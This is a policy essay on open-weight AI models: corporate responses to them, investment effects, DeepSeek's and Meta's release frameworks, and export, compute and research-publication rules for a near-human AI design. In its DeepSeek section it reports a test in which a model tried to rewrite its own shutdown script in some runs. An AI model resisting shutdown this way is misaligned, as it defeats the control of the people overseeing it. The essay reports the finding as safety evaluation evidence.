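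Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published in reply on 24 July, argued that open weights lower costs, prevent customers from becoming dependent on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. Its signatories accepted that developers can't withdraw weights after releasing them, but asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws.

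Most of the first 25 signatories had an obvious business interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips, Dell sells servers and Microsoft rents out computing power, while Perplexity and Replit build products on models that other companies make. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. That claim depends on what counts as the frontier, since Meta was selling its closed Muse Spark 1.1 at the time.

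Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amazon was missing at first but appears in the list on Microsoft's website.

OpenAI's signature is hard to reconcile with the New York Times account, unless the company wanted limits on Chinese competitors and freedom for its own open models. In the letter, the signers ask the government not to forbid open weights but do not ask companies to publish anything, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and still keep their best models closed.

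Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a separate statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He asked for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, and gave the example of a virus that attackers might make quickly while a vaccine took years to reach everyone.

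Amodei's proposals would also help Anthropic's business, because limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. But Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger or weaken his point about biology.

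The government decided against a ban. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that the new voluntary testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation. In November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

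The US government acted against trade secret theft and restricted access to chips, but American companies could still download K3. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations for allegedly stealing Google's AI trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). From 19 November it required licences for renting large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips.

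### Seven kinds of response and when they pay

Firms have responded to open releases in at least seven ways, and a large company can use several at once.

| Response | Example | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the method and scale it up | Laboratories that adopted R1's training method | The firm has more chips or better data than the publisher |
| Cut prices or give access away | OpenAI and Google in early 2025 | The firm can run models cheaply or has other income |
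| Publish a model of its own | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Free models have already cut the income from models of that quality |
| Move up to products | Anthropic's Claude Code | Customers pay for a finished tool more readily than for a model |
| Hire or buy the authors | Nvidia's talks with Reflection AI | Much of the knowledge is in the authors' heads |
| Seek legal or technical limits | Anthropic's campaign against distillation | Rivals depend on something the firm or a government controls |
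| Support openness | Nvidia, Dell and Microsoft | Free models increase sales of chips, servers or cloud computing |

The clearest case of a firm absorbing an open model comes from a congressional report in November 2026. According to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anysphere got a strong starting point and kept its improvements private. But it makes a product and was not one of the leading laboratories, so we can infer little from its choice about whether Google or OpenAI would drop a design of their own.

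Price cuts work best for firms with low running costs. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that a free model still costs money to run, and that the cost rises with sales. If a company spends 50 cents on computing to earn a dollar, it spends $50 million on $100 million in sales, even if it paid nothing for the weights. After a design is published, the firm with the cheapest chips and electricity could therefore undercut everyone else, including the publisher.

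Moving from models to products is profitable if customers care more about the finished tool than the model inside it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, makes this case in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 percent of the money, and he thinks the value is moving to the software that connects a model to files, tools and stored information. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it isn't neutral. Part of the gap may exist because open models are cheap, or because companies running them on their own computers pay no model developer.

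A laboratory can also keep charging for difficult work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one AI investor said that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business requests and that the other 5 percent might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. This strategy suits a laboratory that stays ahead, because customers need a reason to pay more. It would stop working if a free model were good enough for the hardest 5 percent too.

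There is less evidence about firms hiring the authors or buying their companies. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, and has reportedly considered hiring its core team. But Nvidia wants more open models, so it isn't trying to neutralise a threat. A laboratory threatened by a published near-human design would have a stronger reason to hire its authors, who would know which experiments had failed and what to try next.

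Technical safeguards have slowed some competitors. Anthropic says its safeguards cut the reasoning that others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent, but also lost it some revenue and disrupted legitimate customers. People familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai told Reuters that similar safeguards had delayed both companies' work. One of them said Moonshot had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models instead, so this protection is much weaker if only some of the leading firms adopt it. Safeguards would not help after a full release, because competitors could learn how the system worked without using the firm's service.

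### Whether open models deter investment

Ball claims that open models slow AI development by discouraging investment. This matters to anyone who wants the next system sooner, but not to a firm that only wants to sell chips. He thinks a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American.

Open models discourage investment unless the market grows fast enough to make short leads profitable. Suppose a laboratory spends $9 billion on research, which is Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025, and earns an extra $1 billion a month while it has the best model. It needs a nine-month lead to recover the money. If someone publishes an equally good model after four months, the laboratory recovers $4 billion and loses $5 billion. To break even in that time, it would have to earn an extra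 $2.25 billion a month.

Spending on AI rose after R1 and has kept rising. The Financial Times counted about $410 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 and about $725 billion planned for 2026. In July 2026, the month K3 appeared, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune.

This is fairly good evidence that a strong open model doesn't soon cause investment to fall, though the companies might have spent even more without open models. These four companies are also a poor test of Ball's argument, because they earn most of their money from advertising, shopping, software and cloud services, and much of their spending is on data centres that can run anyone's models.

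OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their own models, so they would probably be affected first. Both were still preparing to go public in summer 2026, which suggests their investors expected good profits despite R1 and K3. Lambert agrees with Ball that open models will slow work at the frontier, but he thinks this is good for society. A slower race would give people more time to solve the problems that new abilities bring, and cheap models would spread the benefits through the economy sooner.

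Releasing a near-human design would be a much harder test of that claim. The laboratories survived R1 and K3 because they kept a lead of a few months and could charge for it. A full release by the leading laboratory would let every firm with enough chips catch up. Investors might then wait for the next publication instead of funding the next discovery, though they would still pay for data centres to run the published system.

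### If the costly version were published

The costly version's $700 million training run would take about 0.3 percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also afford it, and xAI has already completed a run of this size.

Very few other companies could train the costly version. Bloomberg has reported that Moonshot uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba, which make up a substantial part of its computing power. If the chips performed like H100s, Moonshot would need almost two years to train that version on them, and by then the design would probably be out of date.

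The November rule would make this even harder, because a Chinese company that stayed just under the threshold of 750 chips would need about 53 years. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and Z.ai's next large model is already late. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can support long training runs. These delays are the best recent evidence that even strong developers can't use knowledge without chips.

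Each rich firm would probably test the published design against its own and adopt the parts that worked better rather than copy all of it, because its data and code are already adapted to its own chips. A complete copy would take at least 72 days on 200,000 chips, and safety tests would add to that. The publisher would probably keep a lead of a few months, about as long as OpenAI's lead with o1, and then face several large competitors selling almost the same thing.

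A licence like K3's would do little to stop a large firm from using a published AGI design. Copyright protects code and text but not the method they describe, so the firm could write its own code, train its own weights and owe the publisher nothing. Moonshot's licence has more force because cloud companies that want K3 have to use Moonshot's weights.

Smaller companies would mostly get the system from whichever firms trained it. If the publisher also released the weights, any company with a few million dollars' worth of chips might run it, as with K3, although a near-human model could be larger. Nvidia, Dell and the cloud companies would gain from this activity and would probably support the release, as they supported open weights in July.

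### If the cheap version were published

A cheap design would reach far more people, but the richest firms might still benefit most. They could adopt it, improve it with their extra chips, keep the improvements secret and so pull ahead again. The historical evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rich firms adopt the design quickly | Other laboratories adopted R1's method almost at once | That they would do the same with a design unlike their own |
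| They improve it faster than others | Anthropic and OpenAI, with far more chips than Moonshot, still had the best models when K3 came out | That extra chips help as much when training is cheap |
| They keep the improvements secret | OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed, and Anysphere kept its coding model | Very little |
| Their lead is worth paying for | Businesses pay more for the best models on hard problems | That customers would want much more than near-human ability |

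The second step is the least certain, because nobody knows how much extra chips would speed up improvements to a near-human design. Suppose the speed of improvement is proportional to the number of chips raised to some power, a. If a is 0.5, a firm with 200,000 chips improves its system about 14 times as fast as a group with 1,000. If a is 0.2, the firm is only about three times as fast. If a is zero, because progress depends entirely on rare ideas, the extra chips don't help.

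Small groups could also work together. A thousand groups with 1,000 chips each would have a million chips, five times as many as the firm, so they could run as many useful experiments even if four-fifths of their work was duplicated or wasted. But they couldn't easily combine their chips for one very large training run. The firm would also read everything they published and add it to its own secret results, so working together could narrow its lead but not remove it while the firm used public ideas as well as anyone else.

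A powerful company or government that wanted open models could do more. Nvidia has a business reason to pay for them, and Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in July 2026, according to Interconnects. If such a sponsor had as many chips as the leading laboratories and published its improvements, the laboratories would struggle to stay far ahead. Moonshot's example suggests that the sponsor would have to be rich, because publishing its work wouldn't make up for a shortage of chips.

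The publisher could try to use its licence to prevent secret improvements. Some open-source software licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the changes. A similar licence for an AGI design would be very hard to enforce, because a laboratory could sell access to its system without distributing it, and outsiders couldn't see which training methods it had used.

Theft, staff moves and distillation would also shorten the lead, though the recent safeguards suggest that firms can slow distillation if they accept the drawbacks. Government limits on chips would have much less effect than in the costly case, because a company with 750 H100s, about the threshold in the November rule, could train the cheap version in 39 days.

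Customers might also stop caring which company had the best system. If the published system did most office work well, a hospital or an insurer might run it itself and ignore a better one. Uren reports that in August 2026 American users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, sent 60 percent of their requests to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. They chose these cheaper models even though better closed ones were available. The congressional report warns that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run the models on their own computers.

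The rich firms might also fail to pull ahead of one another. Several would start from the same design at about the same time, with similar numbers of chips, and the best laboratories were already within a few months of each other in 2025. The rich firms would probably outperform small groups on the hardest work, while competition among them kept prices low enough for many customers to buy from them anyway.

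## Whether safety rules or governments would stop a release

A firm's own safety rules or its government might prevent it from publishing a near-human design. Some AI companies have set out when they will and won't release a model, and China, the United States and the European Union have laws or draft rules on powerful AI. Most of these rules concern finished models, and it is much less clear whether they would cover a paper explaining how to build one.

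### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether a model is safe to release. The company considers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. For each danger, it compares the new model with the strongest model anyone can already download and with the leading closed models, then assigns a level.

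| Level | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | A standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a documented margin of safety |

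A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek won't accept. The margin of safety is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek sets the level separately for each danger instead of using an overall ranking. A model with ordinary results overall could still be the best in the world at hacking.

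DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model through its website or API and whether to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The online service has filters that block some dangerous requests and answers, but they run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with a download, so DeepSeek switches them off when testing every model it plans to publish.

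A provider's filters can greatly reduce a model's unsafe behaviour. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports an outside test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, about a week before the policy came out. In the test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them.

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee that approves releases has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. So most of the people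 who approve a release work for the company that wants to release the model, although DeepSeek keeps its testing teams independent of its release teams.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and, according to ChinaTechNews, has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin for its strongest models. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether that margin is wide or narrow. Still, the policy is a change from earlier in 2026, when DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would open even its strongest models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, a Russian newspaper report that relies on translated accounts of the meeting.

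### How the levels would apply to a near-human system

A near-human system ahead of every other model would probably be at L3 for all four dangers. DeepSeek would then have to show a margin of safety for a kind of system nobody had studied, even though anyone who downloaded it could retrain it. That would be very hard to do honestly, so the policy would probably stop DeepSeek from releasing the weights, at least at first.

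The levels depend on what other companies have published, so a model's level can fall without the model becoming any safer. Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 for hacking. If a competitor then publishes a downloadable model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval for hacking.

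This reasoning is sensible, since a weaker model adds little to the existing danger. But one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone who uses a similar rule.

The policy leaves a larger gap for papers, because it is unclear whether a paper on a near-human design would need the committee's approval. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework for the risks of its own models, and that it covers two release channels, weights and online services. DeepSeek has also published papers describing its methods, and other laboratories adopted R1's training method from one of them.

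### Meta's framework

In its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta first listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated attack that breaks into a well-protected corporate network, or a person with little skill making a known biological weapon. It then asked how much a model would help someone cause one of them.

If a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would class it as critical and stop developing it. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the whole attack, Meta would class it as high risk. It would not release the model and would limit access to a small research team while looking for ways to make it safer. Meta could release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards.

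DeepSeek and Meta both judge a model partly by what people could already do without it. DeepSeek first compares models with one another, while Meta asks whether a model makes a particular disaster more likely. A near-human system could do much of a skilled hacker's work, so it would probably count as at least high risk under Meta's 2025 rules.

Outsiders would again have to trust the company. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models that year without a public assessment against its own framework, which did not commit it to one. In October 2026, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds, which is more than it said in 2025 but still only the company's word. Published safety results are also rare in China. An October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, cited by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, found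 them for only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

### Whether firms would keep their own rules

A company can change its own rules at any time. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will strictly keep their voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit. But the same article mentions two companies that accepted delays. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

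A rule against publishing should be easier to keep than a rule against training, because a firm that sells access to AI would usually want to keep its design private anyway. The rule would be harder to keep at a company that expected to profit from publishing, such as a chipmaker, because its safety team would be asking it to give up the resulting sales.

### What Beijing has proposed

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, through the law or by other means. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since they allowed the release of all three. He also warns against reading too much into Xi Jinping's praise for open source in a July speech. Xi called for security and control in the same speech, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided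 how to balance them with openness.

China's rules may soon become tighter. In November 2026, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported in the Business Standard that the Commerce Ministry had published a draft the month before. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that officials consider "world-leading", which would almost certainly include a near-human system, could also face limits on their use abroad. Putting such a system's weights on an international website would make it available abroad, so a Chinese firm might need permission.

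Several Chinese companies had become more cautious by the time of that report:

| Company | What it did | Whether the draft required it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights | No, but the draft may have influenced it |
| Tencent | Reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release | No, but the draft may have influenced it |
| Moonshot AI | Did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro | No, but the draft may have influenced it |
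| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about weaknesses before publishing the weights in August | No, since it came before the draft |

Draft rules aren't legally binding, but officials can still tell companies what they want. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a Reuters report from July that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials at those meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. A company that attended might start complying before the rules are final.

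Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep its flagship closed. It had already sold Qwen 3 Max and the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API. Webster thinks the Qwen 3.6 decision was probably a business one, because Alibaba can use a closed model to attract customers to its large cloud service. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish the weights in full, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max but asked other companies hosting it for a share of their revenue. The public evidence doesn't show whether money or the draft mattered more to its latest decision.

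Some Chinese scholars want rules that go further. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology with regulators. Advanced technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls. In principle, no one could open-source core technology that affects national security. Cheung and Wang's account of the proposal refers to technology as well as models, so the rules could cover a published design. They were still a proposal in August.

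### Why China's tolerance might not last

Beijing's record of allowing open releases is fairly weak evidence that it would allow the release of a near-human design, because at least one reason for it would no longer apply. Webster suggests that officials feel safe partly because Chinese models are about six months behind American ones. Americans will probably discover any dangerous new ability first, which gives Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. Beijing would not have that warning if a Chinese company led the world.

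A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang the other reason. He said publishing today's best weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, the one country that has enough, already has stronger models. His argument would still be partly true of the costly version of a near-human design. It would be wrong for the cheap version, because any group that could rent 1,000 chips could build a system better than anything the United States had.

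Beijing has strong reasons to favor open models. Cheung and Wang argue that these models help Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware, win China influence in poorer countries, and let the government and army run AI offline, where no foreign company can cut it off. But Beijing could get the last of these benefits from a near-human design without letting anyone else have the design.

### American export law

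The American government decided in August 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme, so a firm could publish one without first showing it to officials through that programme.

American export controls also have an unusual gap for published information. They normally cover unpublished technology, including technology emailed to a foreign partner. But under the Commerce Department's rules, they generally don't apply to unclassified technology once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions. A company might therefore need a licence to send its design to a laboratory in France, but not to publish it online.

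A January 2025 rule on AI took the same approach. Cheung and Wang explain that it would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but not published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August 2026.

Officials can act quickly without a general rule. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The directive required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every customer's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

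The government could probably send a similar order to a firm that planned to share a near-human design with a foreign partner. It would find it harder to stop publication under export law, because the rules don't cover information once it is published. It could still pressure the firm informally, since most large AI companies want government contracts, permits for data centres and friendly regulators. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of the first AGI project to tell the White House about it, which would give officials a chance to object before the firm published anything.

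### Rules based on compute and revenue

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report to the European Commission. Training the costly version would take 50 times the threshold, and training the cheap version would take a tenth of it. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a smaller model based on its capabilities, but officials would need to know about the model first.

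California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires their developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois also has a $500 million revenue test. A small laboratory that discovered a design that was cheap to train would fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds.

| Rule | Weights of the costly version | Weights of the cheap version | A paper describing the design |
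|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered only if the Commission acts | Not covered |
| California threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered, but the firm can publish them | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chinese draft on "world-leading" models | Probably covered, if adopted | Probably covered, if adopted | Unclear |
| American export controls | Not covered once public | Not covered once public | Not covered once public |

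Publishing a paper on even the costly version would fall outside the European and Californian rules, because a paper doesn't put a model on the market. The rules would apply later, to companies that used the paper to build large models. They would cover the costly version fairly well, but most groups that trained the cheap version would be under the thresholds.

Governments could lower the thresholds. A limit just below 10²⁴ FLOP would catch the low-compute version, but also ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V2 from 2024, whose developers pose no unusual danger. It would also go out of date quickly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as in the older estimate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need 10²⁴ in a little over two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold annual fall, which would shorten that to about 15 months. Byrnes's estimate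 for a brain-like system is only about 2×10²² FLOP, and a limit that low would cover a great deal of normal research.

### Proposals to restrict research

If thresholds can't cover a design that takes little compute to train, a government could try to stop people from discovering or publishing one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about what the low-compute version would need. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and a method for training powerful AI on a few chips would do both.

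Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a narrower limit on 30 November 2026. According to 刘, he thinks governments or companies should consider a speed limit on AI systems that help develop their successors, so that the process doesn't become too fast to control. This would leave human researchers free to publish, but it would be difficult to apply to thousands of groups with their own copies of a near-human system.

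The main reason for accepting limits like these is Bostrom's vulnerable world argument, since regulating a catastrophic discovery after publication would be too late.

*Free speech.* In the United States, the First Amendment protects scientific papers, and a federal appeals court held in 2000 that it also protects computer source code. Courts are especially reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. In the closest precedent, from 1979, a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case relied on a law that makes certain nuclear information secret, and no equivalent law covers AI.

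The government would have more control over work it had paid for or classified. It can also order a patent application kept secret if it thinks publishing it would harm national security, so a firm that tried to patent its design before releasing it could give officials a chance to stop the release.

Other countries have weaker protection for publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he could publish a paper on making bird flu spread between ferrets. He got the licence and published the paper. A government could apply the same kind of rule to an AI paper if its export controls covered the subject.

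Meyers et al. (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. A ban on publishing a design would be harder to enforce, since a design is easier to copy and carry than weights. In the 1990s, American export rules covered strong encryption software but not printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, took it abroad and scanned it back into a computer.

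A ban could still slow the spread of a design, because most researchers obey the law and large companies have too much to lose by breaking it. But it would be least effective against the careless or criminal groups that its supporters fear most. It would also do little if a laboratory in a country that had not joined the ban found the same method.

To stop a dangerous result from being published, officials would have to recognise it first, which is often impossible. The Transformer paper was mainly about translating between languages, and an official who read it in 2017 would have had no reason to expect it to lead to ChatGPT. A rule strict enough to catch such papers would have to cover almost any work that made training more efficient, including work that makes hospital software cheaper or lets universities study large models.

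Safety research would suffer too, since outside researchers need to know how systems work to find their faults. The treaty's supporters would accept some of this loss because they think the alternative could be human extinction. People who consider that outcome unlikely, or who think a ban would fail anyway, have much less reason to accept it.

A narrower rule might avoid some of these drawbacks. A government could require firms to report any result that greatly reduced the compute needed for near-human ability, and give officials a short period to examine it before publication. Officials would see only a few papers a year, and most research would continue as before. The rule would depend on firms reporting their own discoveries, so it would work for a large, law-abiding company that wanted to publish, but it would not prevent the theft of a design that a company had kept secret.
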